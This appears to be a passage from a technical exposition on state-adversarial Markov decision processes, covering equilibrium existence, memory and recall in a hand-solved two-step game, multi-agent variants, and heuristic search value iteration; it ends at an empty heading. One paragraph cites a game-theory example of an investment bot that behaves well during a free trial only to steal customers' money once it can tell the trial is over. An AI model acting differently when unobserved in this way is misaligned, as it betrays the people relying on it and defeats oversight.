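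The same lemma shows that, for a given $b$, the agent policies with the highest robust value are exactly those that appear in some equilibrium. Every equilibrium policy has the highest robust value, as with any saddle point. Conversely, any equilibrium adversary policy $\pi_2^*$ holds every agent policy to at most $v$, while an agent policy with the highest robust value guarantees at least $v$. That agent policy therefore earns exactly $v$ against $\pi_2^*$, and neither player can gain by changing policy.

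Conversely, if a policy's exploitability is $\delta$, that policy and $\pi_2^*$ form a $\delta$-Nash equilibrium. A researcher can therefore look for a policy with a high robust value without also finding the adversary's equilibrium policy. Checking how close that robust value is to $v$ still requires an upper bound on $v$.

### From finite to infinite horizons

The number of plans is infinite if the game never stops, so the minimax theorem for finite games no longer applies. The proof gets round this by solving longer and longer finite games. Let $V^N$ be the return from the first $N$ steps, and suppose that no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. Whatever the two players do, the later steps can change the return by at most

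$$\epsilon_N = \sum_{t=N}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{\max} = \frac{R_{\max}\,\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

Take an equilibrium $(\pi_1^N, \pi_2^N)$ of the $N$-step game and let both players do anything at all afterwards. If the agent switches to some other policy $\pi_1$, then

$$V(b; \pi_1, \pi_2^N) \le V^N(b; \pi_1, \pi_2^N) + \epsilon_N \le V^N(b; \pi_1^N, \pi_2^N) + \epsilon_N \le V(b; \pi_1^N, \pi_2^N) + 2\epsilon_N.$$

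The first and last inequalities use the bound on later rewards, and the middle one uses the equilibrium of the finite game. The same argument works for the adversary, so an exact equilibrium of the finite game is a $2\epsilon_N$-Nash equilibrium of the infinite one. If no reward is negative, later steps cannot lower the return, and the error falls to $\epsilon_N$.

To prove that an exact equilibrium exists, Kaplowitz and colleagues write each policy as an infinite list of probabilities, one for each history and available action. Any infinite sequence of such lists has a subsequence in which every entry converges, and they apply this to the equilibria for $N = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Policies that nearly agree over the early steps give nearly the same return, because discounting makes later steps unimportant. Since $\epsilon_N$ shrinks to zero, the limiting pair therefore satisfies both equilibrium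 conditions exactly. The argument needs $\gamma < 1$, whereas the finite game can also be undiscounted.

The bound also gives the number of steps needed for a chosen accuracy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.1 requires

$$100 \times 0.99^N \le 0.1,$$

or about 690 steps. An error of 1 still requires 459. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 takes only 44. The bound is cautious, since it allows for the largest possible loss at every later step. But even with three reports and two actions, the agent could face more than $10^{535}$ histories at the last of those 690 or so steps. The proof establishes that an equilibrium exists without offering a practical way to find one.

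### Several agents

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extended the SA-MDP to teams. In its state-adversarial Markov game, several agents share one reward, and each has its own adversary, which chooses what that agent sees. All policies are stationary.

Their main example has two agents and two states. In the first state, the agents earn 1 if they choose the same action. In the second, they earn 1 if they choose different actions. Choosing the same action always moves them to the other state, and choosing different actions leaves them where they are. Choosing the same action therefore works much like A2 in the three-state game, and choosing different actions works much like A1, which leads to the same conflict. No single joint policy is best from both states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always choosing different actions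 has a robust value of 0 from the first state and 100 from the second, while choosing at random gives 50 from both.

A robust equilibrium instead requires that no single agent or adversary can gain by changing its own policy, whatever the current state. Han and colleagues proved with a counterexample that such an equilibrium need not exist either. Policies that form an equilibrium for one state may conflict with those that form one for another, and the agents can't tell which state they are in.

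They solve this by fixing the initial distribution and maximising the expected worst-case return. A maximising policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, because the worst-case return varies continuously with the policy. This result is weaker than the 2026 lemma. It shows that the team has a best policy to commit to, but not that the adversaries have a policy that holds the team to the same value.

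He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They proved that a robust equilibrium for every state exists, again with stationary policies, under five assumptions. The first four roughly match the setting of Han and colleagues: rewards are bounded, the sets of states and actions are finite, the rules don't change over time, and all agents share one reward. The settings differ in the fifth assumption, which requires that, for any given true state, each move available to the adversary produces a different report and every allowed report corresponds to some move.

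This fifth assumption can't be enough to explain the disagreement. He and colleagues take it to mean that a deterministic adversary only permutes the states, which the agents could undo if they knew the permutation. But the assumption concerns one true state at a time, so it still allows the adversary to report S1 in every state. With a single agent, the three-state game meets all five assumptions. An equilibrium for every state would require a stationary policy that is best from every state, and this game has none.

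The conflict probably comes from a step in the proof that builds a separate game for each true state. Whatever the report, the agent should play A2 in the game for S1 and A1 in the game for S2. Solving the games separately gives a value of 100 everywhere, but an agent that sees only the report can't follow both solutions. The existence result therefore needs a further condition, at least for a single agent.

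Even when a robust equilibrium exists, a team may earn much less in it than it could. He and colleagues tested a learning algorithm on a game with the same rewards as the example above, except that the state changes only when the agents earn a reward. In the equilibrium it found, both agents choose at random and earn 50. Neither can improve on this alone, because its partner's random choice makes the two actions match half the time whatever it does. But if one agent always plays the same action and the other alternates between the two, starting with a match, they earn 100 from the first state and 99 from the second. The adversaries can't interfere with this plan because neither agent looks at its reports.

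He and colleagues also extend their theorem to policies that use the last few reports. Such policies would not let the agents alternate in this way, because once an adversary has sent the same report often enough to fill an agent's memory, every later step looks the same to that agent. A history-dependent policy, as the 2026 lemma defines it, can also use the agent's own past actions and the length of its record, which are enough to keep count.

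## A two-step game solved by hand

In the three-state game, the adversary could do the most harm by always sending the same report, so it didn't need memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed a two-step game in which the adversary gains by remembering the agent's first action. They give the game a value of 0 if both players have memory and 0.25 if both are Markovian. Both numbers can be derived by hand, but the agent cannot guarantee 0.25 without some memory, so that number is not a value in the usual sense.

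### The rules

Play starts in s0, which the adversary must report truthfully. The agent chooses A or B. A leads to s2 or s3 and B leads to s1 or s2, each with probability 1/2. A third action, C, carries a penalty of 10 at this point, so the agent never takes it. The adversary sees the new state and sends a report, the agent chooses A, B or C, and the game ends. Only this second choice earns a reward, and there is no discounting.

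| True state | Allowed reports | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | s1, s2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| s2 | s2, s3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| s3 | s3, s1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Action B gives a reward of 2 in s2 but a loss in s1 and s3. With accurate reports, the agent plays B only in s2 and avoids any loss elsewhere. Since s2 comes up half the time after either first action, the agent's average reward is 1.

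The first report is always s0, so the agent's first action is the only useful thing either player could remember at the second step. Giving the agent the step number doesn't help, because it can already tell the step from the report. Stationary and Markovian policies are therefore the same here, and neither can depend on the first action.

### Both players remember the first action

The agent can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by playing B at the second step, whatever the report. It then wins 2 or loses 2 with equal probability, and the adversary cannot change those odds.

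The adversary can limit the agent to an expected payoff of 0 by making its reports uninformative. If the agent played A first, the adversary reports s3 in both s2 and s3. The two states remain equally likely, so the agent expects −1.5 from A, 0 from B and −0.5 from C. If the agent played B first, the adversary reports s2 in both s1 and s2, and the agent expects −0.5 from A, 0 from B and −0.5 from C. The agent can't do better than 0 in either case, so the value of the game is 0.

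### The adversary forgets the first action

When the true state is s2, this adversary reports s3 if the agent began with A and s2 if it began with B. An adversary that can't remember the first action has to use the same reporting probabilities in both cases. Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the probabilities that an adversary without this memory reports truthfully in s1, s2 and s3.

Suppose the agent plays A first and then responds to the reports as well as it can.

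1. A report of s1 can only come from s3. The agent plays C and earns 0.
2. A report of s2 can only come from s2. The agent plays B and earns 2, which adds $q_2$ to its expected return.
3. A report of s3 can come from either state. Playing B adds $1 - q_2 - q_3$ to the expected return, and playing C adds $-(1-q_2)/2$. A is never better than C.

The agent's best expected return after starting with A is therefore

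$$v_A = \max\{\,1 - q_3,\;\; \tfrac{3}{2} q_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}.$$

If it starts with B, the ambiguous report is s2, and the same steps give

$$v_B = \max\{\,q_1,\;\; 1 - \tfrac{3}{2} q_2\,\}.$$

An agent that knows these probabilities picks the first action with the larger return. The second terms in the two formulas always sum to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more, and the adversary cannot push the agent's return below 1/4. The adversary holds the return to exactly 1/4 with $(q_1, q_2, q_3) = (0, \tfrac12, 1)$. Kaplowitz and colleagues find the same minimum by splitting the possible probabilities into four regions and solving each one.

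The formulas also show why an adversary without memory cannot hold the agent to 0 after both A and B. It needs $q_3 = 1$ and $q_2 \le 1/3$ after A, but $q_1 = 0$ and $q_2 \ge 2/3$ after B, and no single $q_2$ satisfies both conditions. An adversary with memory can use a different $q_2$ in each case, and the one that the authors' solver found uses 1/3 after A and 1 after B.

Kaplowitz and colleagues conclude that the agent is strictly worse off against an adversary with memory, even when the agent has memory too. That is correct if the agent could count on 0.25 against an adversary without memory.

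### Can a Markovian agent secure 0.25?

The calculation above finds the min-max, which the agent can guarantee only if the game between Markovian players has a saddle point. The paper doesn't calculate how much a Markovian agent can guarantee. The check below is not from the paper and needs only the reward table.

The Markovian equilibrium printed in the paper pairs the adversary $(0, \tfrac12, 1)$ with an agent that plays A first and then answers reports of s1, s2 and s3 with A, B and C. Against this adversary, the agent averages 0.5 in s2 and earns 0 in s3, for an expected return of 0.25. But the adversary can do better by reporting s3 in s2 and s1 in s3. The agent then plays C in s2, earning −1, and A in s3, earning −2, so its expected return falls to −1.5. The adversary needs no memory to make this change, so the printed pair is not an equilibrium.

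Part of the damage comes from the agent's poor response to s1, a report that the printed adversary never sends after A. If the agent answered s1 with C instead, it would still earn 0.25 against the printed adversary, and its worst case would improve to −0.5. It could guarantee 0 by always playing B at the second step.

In fact, no Markovian agent can secure more than 0:

1. In s2, the adversary can send whichever of the reports s2 and s3 makes the agent less likely to play B. Let $m$ be the probability of B after that report. The agent then earns $2m - (1-m) = 3m - 1$ in s2.
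2. In s1 the adversary can report s2, and in s3 it can report s3. The agent plays B with probability at least $m$ after either report, so it earns at most $-2m$.
3. Whatever the first action, s2 comes up half the time, so the expected return is at most $(3m - 1 - 2m)/2 = (m-1)/2$. This is never above 0.

The max-min between Markovian players is therefore 0 and the min-max is 0.25, so the game has no equilibrium in Markovian policies. The existence proof covers only players who can use their full histories.

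The gap also limits how good an approximate equilibrium can be. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that, for any family of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium can exist only if the gap between the max-min and min-max values is at most $2\epsilon$. With a gap of 0.25, $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.125.

One pair of policies reaches this limit. The agent plays A first, then C if the report is s1 and B otherwise. The adversary uses $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac78)$. The agent's expected return is 0.125. By switching policies, it could raise that to 0.25, and the adversary could lower it to 0, so each player can gain exactly 0.125. No algorithm can find a Markovian equilibrium of this game with an error below 0.125.

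### One coin toss before play

An agent can secure 0.25 against every forgetful adversary if it tosses a fair coin before play, remembers the result, and uses it to choose between two plans.

| Plan | First action | If the report is s1 | If it is s2 | If it is s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | C | B | C |
| Tails | B | A | A | B |

With heads, the agent earns 0 in s3 whatever the report. In s2 it earns 2 if the report is true and −1 if it is false, so its expected return is $\tfrac32 q_2 - \tfrac12$. With tails, it earns 0 in s1 whatever the report. In s2 it earns −1 if the report is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected return is $1 - \tfrac32 q_2$. The two expected returns average 1/4, whatever the adversary's probabilities are.

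An adversary that knew the agent's plan would reduce the return to −0.5 by always lying in s2 against the heads plan, or always telling the truth there against the tails plan. A forgetful adversary doesn't know which plan it faces, and any report in s2 that lowers one plan's return raises the other's by the same amount.

The agent can't get this guarantee by tossing a new coin at each step. Suppose it plays A or B first with equal probability, and then answers each report with the heads response or the tails response, again with equal probability. Against the adversary $(0, \tfrac12, 1)$, each plan earns 0.25, but this step-by-step mixture earns −0.25 because it can combine the first move of one plan with the response of the other. For example, the agent may begin with A and then answer a report of s3 with B, which belongs to the tails plan and loses 2 if the state really is s3.

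A player using a mixed strategy picks a whole plan at random, while a player using a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each decision. The two kinds of strategy need not be equivalent here, because Kuhn's theorem requires perfect recall, which a Markovian agent lacks. Zhu and Lin (2025) proved a related result in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*. They compared an opponent who draws one memoryless policy before a match with an opponent who randomises over the same policies afresh at every step. Both opponents give the other player the same expected return if the game has only one state, but the returns can differ if it has several.

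The difference is easier to see if we picture the forgetful agent as a team. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat such an agent and a team as equivalent in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*. In the two-step game, one member chooses the first action and another chooses the second, with no communication during play. They secure 0.25 if they can toss a shared coin beforehand to agree on a plan, but 0 if each has only a private coin.

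### Which player's memory matters

Remembering a coin toss takes one bit of memory, so Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their analysis of forgetful players. In the two-step game, remembering the coin amounts to remembering the first action, because the heads plan begins with A and the tails plan with B. An agent that remembers its first action can therefore play A or B with equal probability and then follow the rest of the plan that starts with that action.

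So 0.25 is the value of the game in which the agent remembers the first action and the adversary doesn't. The table lists the value for all four combinations of whether each player remembers that action, when players randomise at each step.

| Agent remembers | Adversary remembers | Most the agent can secure | Least the adversary can hold it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.25 |
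| No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 0.25 |

The drop from 0.25 to 0 that Kaplowitz and colleagues describe comes entirely from the adversary's memory. The agent's own memory raises its guarantee from 0 to 0.25 against an adversary without memory, but against an adversary with memory the guarantee is 0 whether or not the agent has memory.

In a zero-sum game, remembering more never reduces the payoff a player can guarantee itself, because the player can ignore what it remembers. In games where both players could gain, remembering more can lead to a worse outcome. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) gives an example in which an investment bot offers a customer a free trial before managing her money. If the bot cannot tell whether the trial is over, cheating would probably get it caught during the trial, so it behaves well and the customer can trust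 it. If it can tell, it will behave well during the trial and then steal the money. The customer foresees this and declines the service, which leaves both worse off.

The coin-tossing agent's guarantee holds only if the adversary doesn't remember the agent's first action. An adversary that remembers it knows which plan the agent is using. It can then lie in s2 after A and tell the truth there after B, which reduces the agent's return to −0.5. The adversary in an SA-MDP already sees every true state, so it's hard to justify assuming that it can't also keep a record of the agent's actions. An agent that needs a guarantee is therefore safer always playing B at the second step, which secures a return of 0.

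### Forgetful players in other games

The missing equilibrium is an instance of a known problem. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) shows by counterexample that a finite game may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies if a player can forget. Tewolde and colleagues recast the counterexample as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can succeed only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper has to guess the side.

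If either player favours one side, the other can take advantage, so in an equilibrium both would have to choose each side half the time. But a shooter who does this at both steps often fails to match her earlier choice. Against a goalkeeper who chooses each side half the time, she would do better to pick one side and stick to it, which the goalkeeper could exploit, so the game has no equilibrium. With the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use, the highest payoff she can guarantee herself is 0, while the lowest the goalkeeper can hold her to is 1. If she could toss a coin once and remember the result, she could kick left or right with equal probability without ever mismatching, and the game would have an equilibrium.

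Limited memory doesn't always cause this problem. Zhu and Lin proved that if all players can see the true state, an equilibrium exists for any fixed limit on how many past steps they may use, including none. A player who sees the state and plays against a stationary opponent faces an ordinary MDP. If two stationary policies are both optimal there from every state, randomising between them at each step is optimal too. In the two-step game, the heads and tails plans are both best responses to $(0, \tfrac12, 1)$, but the step-by-step mixture of them is not, because the agent responds to a report without seeing the state, and the right response depends on its first action.

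Restricting players to simple policies can also make a game harder to solve. Tewolde and colleagues proved that it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete to distinguish games with an exact equilibrium in behavioural strategies from games without even an approximate one. $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. The result holds even for two-player zero-sum games in which players always know whether they have faced a decision before. It covers games with forgetful players in general, so particular SA-MDPs may be easier.

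Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) developed a method for such games in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*. The method expresses each player's expected payoff as a polynomial in the players' probabilities and solves increasingly large optimisation problems. This process converges to an equilibrium in behavioural strategies if there is one, and otherwise certifies that none exists. Carminati and colleagues instead allow players to choose at random between whole plans, which ensures that an equilibrium exists, although finding one is still NP-hard. They convert the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, which may be exponentially larger.

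Zheng and colleagues note that an equilibrium of a zero-sum game can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game tree if both players have perfect recall from the start. The tree grows so quickly that this is practical only for short games, unless the algorithm can avoid searching most of the tree.

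## Solving a small game to a guaranteed error

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) avoids searching much of the game tree by working with the agent's beliefs and concentrating on those that affect the value at the start. Kaplowitz and colleagues apply it to SA-MDPs by first rewriting the SA-MDP as a one-sided partially observable stochastic game (one-sided POSG). HSVI then tightens a lower and an upper bound on that game's value until they differ by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. The two bounds also supply a policy for each player.

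Most of these techniques predate the SA-MDP work. HSVI was originally a method for single-agent POMDPs. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) showed how to solve games in which a pursuer chases an evader who sees everything, using values that depend on the pursuer's belief rather than the full history. In 2017, Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček adapted HSVI to one-sided games in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues presented the full theory in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020, published in a journal in 2023).

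### Splitting each time step in two

In a one-sided POSG, both players act simultaneously in every stage, whereas in an SA-MDP the adversary moves first and the agent responds to the report. Kaplowitz and colleagues reconcile the two by splitting each time step into two half-steps. In each half-step, only one player has a real choice, and the other has a single dummy action, written $\bot_1$ for the agent and $\bot_2$ for the adversary.

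Every state $s$ gets a duplicate $\bar s$, which means that the true state is $s$ and the agent has just received its report.

| | First half-step | Second half-step |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | $\bar s$ |
| Agent's allowed actions | $\bot_1$ only | All of $A$ |
| Adversary's allowed actions | The reports in $B(s)$ | $\bot_2$ only |
| What the agent then observes | The report $o$ | A fixed signal $\bar o$ |
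| Next state | $\bar s$ | $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ |
| Reward | 0 | $R(s,a)/\sqrt{\gamma}$ |

The discount factor for each half-step is $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so that two half-steps together discount by $\gamma$. If the half-steps are numbered from 0, the reward for time step $t$ arrives at half-step $2t+1$ and contributes

$$(\sqrt{\gamma})^{2t+1} \cdot \frac{R(s^t,a^t)}{\sqrt{\gamma}} = \gamma^t R(s^t,a^t),$$

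exactly as in the original game. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward of 1 becomes 1.054 and each half-step discounts by 0.949. At the first time step, $0.949 \times 1.054$ gives back 1.

The dummy moves are forced, so a player learns nothing from having them in its record. Every policy in the SA-MDP therefore matches exactly one allowed policy in the new game. Matching pairs of policies produce the same reports, actions and states with the same probabilities, and hence the same return. If a player gains by switching policies in one game, the matching switch gains the same amount in the other. The policies that match an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of either game therefore form an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the other.

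The allowed-action sets add to the standard one-sided POSG, where a player can use any of its actions in any state. A large penalty for forbidden moves, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for a single adversary, would also keep the players within the rules, but HSVI's initial bounds depend on the largest and smallest possible rewards, so the bounds would start much further apart.

If the allowed actions differed between two states that the agent could not otherwise tell apart, the agent could use the list of actions to work out which state it was in. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore require the list to be the same in every state that is possible given the agent's record. The new game always meets this condition because the half-steps alternate and the agent knows which one it is in.

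### How reports change the agent's belief

Suppose the agent assigns probability $b(s)$ to each state before a report, and the adversary sends report $o$ from state $s$ with probability $\pi_2(o \mid s)$. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief after the report is

$$b_o(s) = \frac{b(s)\, \pi_2(o \mid s)}{P(o)}, \qquad P(o) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, \pi_2(o \mid s).$$

The agent then takes an action $a$, and its belief about the next state is

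$$b_{o,a}(s') = \sum_s b_o(s)\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

These formulas use the adversary's reporting probabilities, the report and the action the agent took. The adversary knows all three, so it can compute the agent's belief exactly. If both players had private information, each would need a belief about the other's belief, a belief about that, and so on. Horák and colleagues chose one-sided games to avoid these nested beliefs. Some methods handle nested beliefs by keeping whole histories, but the number of strategies then grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

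The value of the game is a convex function of the initial belief $b$. The adversary sees the starting state, so it can choose its best response to a fixed agent policy separately for each state. The policy's robust value at $b$ is therefore the average of its robust values from the individual states, weighted by $b$, which is linear in $b$. The value of the game is the highest robust value of any policy, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. In the three-state game, for example, the value was the maximum of three expressions linear in $b$.

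Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) proved in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* that convexity also holds for one-sided games with continuous states, provided the game has a value, and they extended HSVI to these games. In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing and sees the pedestrian only through a neural network, which rates the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The pedestrian sees everything and represents the worst case. The network is fixed, so the pedestrian can change what the car observes only by moving.

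### One belief in the two-step game

In the two-step game, the state is equally likely to be s2 or s3 after the agent begins with A. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent assigns to s2 once it has seen the report. The agent then expects $p - 2$ from action A, $4p - 2$ from B and $-p$ from C. A is never better than C, so the agent's value is

$$w(p) = \max\{\,4p - 2,\; -p\,\}.$$

The graph of $w$ has a kink at $p = 0.4$. The agent prefers C below that point and B above it.

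Before the report, $p$ is 1/2. The adversary's choice of reports determines the agent's possible new beliefs, but their average, weighted by the probability of each report, must still be 1/2. Since $w$ is convex, its average over the new beliefs is at least $w(1/2) = 0$. Splitting the belief therefore never hurts the agent, so the adversary would like to reveal nothing. The table gives the results when the adversary is truthful in s3 and varies how often it is truthful in s2.

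| Truthful in s2 | Chance of report s2 | Belief $p$ after it | Chance of report s3 | Belief $p$ after it | Agent's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | – | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/3 of the time | 1/6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1/2 of the time | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Always | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The adversary can hold the agent to 0 by pooling both states on report s3, or by telling the truth in s2 one time in three, even though this sometimes reveals the state. The beliefs 1 and 0.4 both lie on the straight part of the graph where B is best, and splitting a belief along a straight line doesn't change the average. Telling the truth in s2 with any probability from 0 to 1/3 works equally well, so the game has infinitely many equilibria. The solver's answer of 1/3 is at the upper end of this range.

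Pooling works because s2 and s3 share an allowed report. If $B(\text{s2})$ and $B(\text{s3})$ had no report in common, the agent could infer the state from any report and would average 1.

### A lower and an upper bound

Putting the two half-steps back together, the value of the game satisfies

$$v(b) = \min_{\pi_2} \sum_o P(o)\, \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b_o(s)\, R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(b_{o,a}) \Big].$$

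A table of values, like the one used to find the worst adversary, can't hold $v$, because there are infinitely many beliefs. We could in principle store the linear pieces of $v$ instead, but their number grows very quickly. For a single agent with two actions and three observations, one piece can become 2, then 16, then 8,192, and then over a trillion, according to the formula that Horák and colleagues give. HSVI stores only the pieces required for two bounds.

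The algorithm stores the lower bound as a set of vectors, each with one entry per state. Each vector $\alpha$ corresponds to an agent policy, and the entry $\alpha(s)$ is a return that this policy guarantees from state $s$ against every adversary. At belief $b$ the policy guarantees $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$, and the lower bound $V_{LB}(b)$ is the largest such sum over the stored vectors. The algorithm starts with one vector whose entries all equal $L_0$, the return from earning the smallest possible reward forever.

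The upper bound consists of points $(b_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is known to be at least $v(b_i)$. A convex function never rises above a straight line drawn between two points on its graph, so an average of stored points gives an upper bound at the average of their beliefs. The value also cannot change too steeply. Let $U_0$ be the return from earning the largest possible reward for ever, and let the distance between two beliefs be the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Then $v$ changes by at most $\delta = (U_0 - L_0)/2$ per unit of distance. Combining the two facts gives

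$$V_{UB}(b) = \min_{\lambda} \Big[ \sum_i \lambda_i y_i + \delta\, \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i b_i - b \Big\|_1 \Big],$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. At the start, the algorithm stores the value $U_0$ for certainty about each state.

In the two-step game, suppose the algorithm has stored the exact values at $p = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$, and the vector $(2, -2)$ for states s2 and s3, which comes from playing B regardless of the report. If we ignore the discount, the bounds just before the second report are as follows.

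| Belief $p$ | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bounds are still 2 apart at $p = 0$. That doesn't matter if play after A always reaches this point with $p = 1/2$, where the bounds are already equal.

### The linear program at each belief

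To improve the bounds at a belief, HSVI solves a one-stage game in which the current bound stands in for everything that happens later. Each such game is a linear program. For the lower bound at a first half-step, the adversary's variables are the joint probabilities $q(s,o) = b(s)\,\pi_2(o \mid s)$, and it minimises

$$\sqrt{\gamma} \sum_o z_o$$

subject to

$$\sum_{o \in B(s)} q(s,o) = b(s) \;\text{ for every } s, \qquad z_o \ge \sum_s q(s,o)\,\alpha(\bar s) \;\text{ for every } o \text{ and stored } \alpha,$$

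with no $q(s,o)$ negative. Here $z_o$ is the best the agent can expect after report $o$, multiplied by the probability of that report. Bayes' rule would require dividing by $P(o)$, which would make the problem non-linear. Joint probabilities avoid the division. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write the general program for one-sided games in the same way.

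Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value, and here the dual belongs to the agent. For each report $o$, the agent chooses a weighted mix $\alpha_o$ of the stored vectors. It can then count on

$$V_s = \sqrt{\gamma}\, \min_{o \in B(s)} \alpha_o(\bar s)$$

from state $s$, and it maximises $\sum_s b(s) V_s$. The numbers $V_s$ form a new vector for the lower bound. They are valid guarantees for every state, including those that $b$ rules out, so a calculation at one belief can improve the lower bound at many others.

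At a second half-step, the adversary makes no choice, and an action that is best on average at $b$ solves the program. When the agent needs to randomise, it does so through the mix of vectors it chose for the report, since different vectors can lead to different actions.

After A in the two-step game, playing B is worth $2$ in s2 and $-2$ in s3, while playing C is worth $-1$ in s2 and $0$ in s3. At the even belief, the adversary's program has a minimum of 0, which is reached whenever the adversary reports s3 truthfully and reports s2 truthfully at most a third of the time. In the solution to the agent's program, the agent plays B whether it observes s2 or s3, which gives the vector $(2, -2)$.

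The upper bound has a similar program, with stored points in place of vectors. Its optimal value at $b$ becomes a new point.

### Which belief comes next

HSVI improves the bounds in a series of trials, each following one path of play from the initial distribution. The depth $t$ counts half-steps in the transformed game. A trial runs as follows.

1. Start at belief $b$, the initial distribution, with $t = 0$.
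2. Solve the programs for the lower and upper bounds at the current belief, and add the new vector and point.
3. Take the agent's strategy from the upper-bound program and the adversary's from the lower-bound program. For each action and observation, compute the probability that these strategies produce it.
4. Multiply that probability by the excess at the belief that would follow, meaning the amount by which the gap there exceeds the tolerance for depth $t+1$.
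5. If the largest product is positive, move to the belief it belongs to, increase $t$ by 1 and return to step 2.
6. Otherwise, go back along the path to the start, updating both bounds again at each belief.

The algorithm runs new trials until the gap at the initial distribution is at most $\epsilon$.

Both strategies in step 3 are optimistic, since each player relies on the bound more favourable to it. They are useful because the proof shows that, after an update, the gap at a belief is at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the average gap at the beliefs that follow, weighted by the probabilities from step 3. The branch with the largest product therefore contributes most to the excess.

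The tolerance starts at $\rho(0) = \epsilon$ and changes with depth according to

$$\rho(t+1) = \frac{\rho(t) - 2\delta D}{\sqrt{\gamma}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ allows larger gaps at later half-steps because their rewards count for less at the start. The termination proof relies on the small number $D$ as a safety margin.

The two-state car is a convenient example because its game has a known value of 5.5 when both starting states are equally likely. For simplicity, each time step here is a single stage with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, and $D$ is ignored. The bounds start at 0 and 10. In both programs, the adversary's best choice is to send the same report from both states, and the agent's best choice is to drive straight, for an average reward of 0.55. The belief stays even, so the trial keeps returning to it. Each update replaces a bound $x$ with $0.55 + 0.9x$, which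 shrinks the gap between the bounds by a tenth.

The trial visits this belief 33 times before the gap is small enough for the depth it has reached, then updates the bounds there another 33 times on the way back. The bounds are then about 5.495 and 5.504. This one trial solves the game without updating the bounds at any other belief.

### Why the algorithm stops

Horák and colleagues proved that HSVI terminates, and Kaplowitz and colleagues extended the proof to games with allowed-action sets. It has two parts.

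No trial can go on for ever, because the tolerance eventually exceeds $U_0 - L_0$, the largest gap possible. This requires the tolerance to grow with depth, which it does if

$$D < \frac{(1-\sqrt{\gamma})\,\epsilon}{2\delta}.$$

The number of trials is also finite. When a trial turns back at some belief, the gap there is below the tolerance by at least $2\delta D$. Each bound changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance, so the gap changes by at most $2\delta$ per unit and stays within the tolerance at every belief within distance $D$. No later trial can turn back at any of these beliefs at the same depth. Only finitely many beliefs can all be more than $D$ apart, so the trials must end.

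Let $\hat R_{\max}$ and $\hat R_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest rewards in the transformed game. Then $\delta = (\hat R_{\max} - \hat R_{\min})/\big(2(1-\sqrt{\gamma})\big)$, and the condition becomes

$$D < \frac{(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2\, \epsilon}{\hat R_{\max} - \hat R_{\min}}.$$

For the two-state car with $\epsilon = 0.01$, $D$ must be below about 0.000025. Splitting the time steps also loosens the first upper bound from 10 to about 20.5, because $U_0$ counts the largest reward at every half-step, although half of them give no reward.

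Kaplowitz and colleagues left the core of HSVI unchanged. For their proof, they restricted each linear program to allowed actions. They also kept separate vectors and points for each set of states that the agent's record leaves possible, so that no bound mixes situations in which the agent has different actions available. Their program stores results for common states and actions for reuse. When groups of histories overlap only because the adversary could send the same report from a shared state, the program duplicates that state to separate them, which replaces a few large linear programs with many small ones.

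### Reading off the two policies

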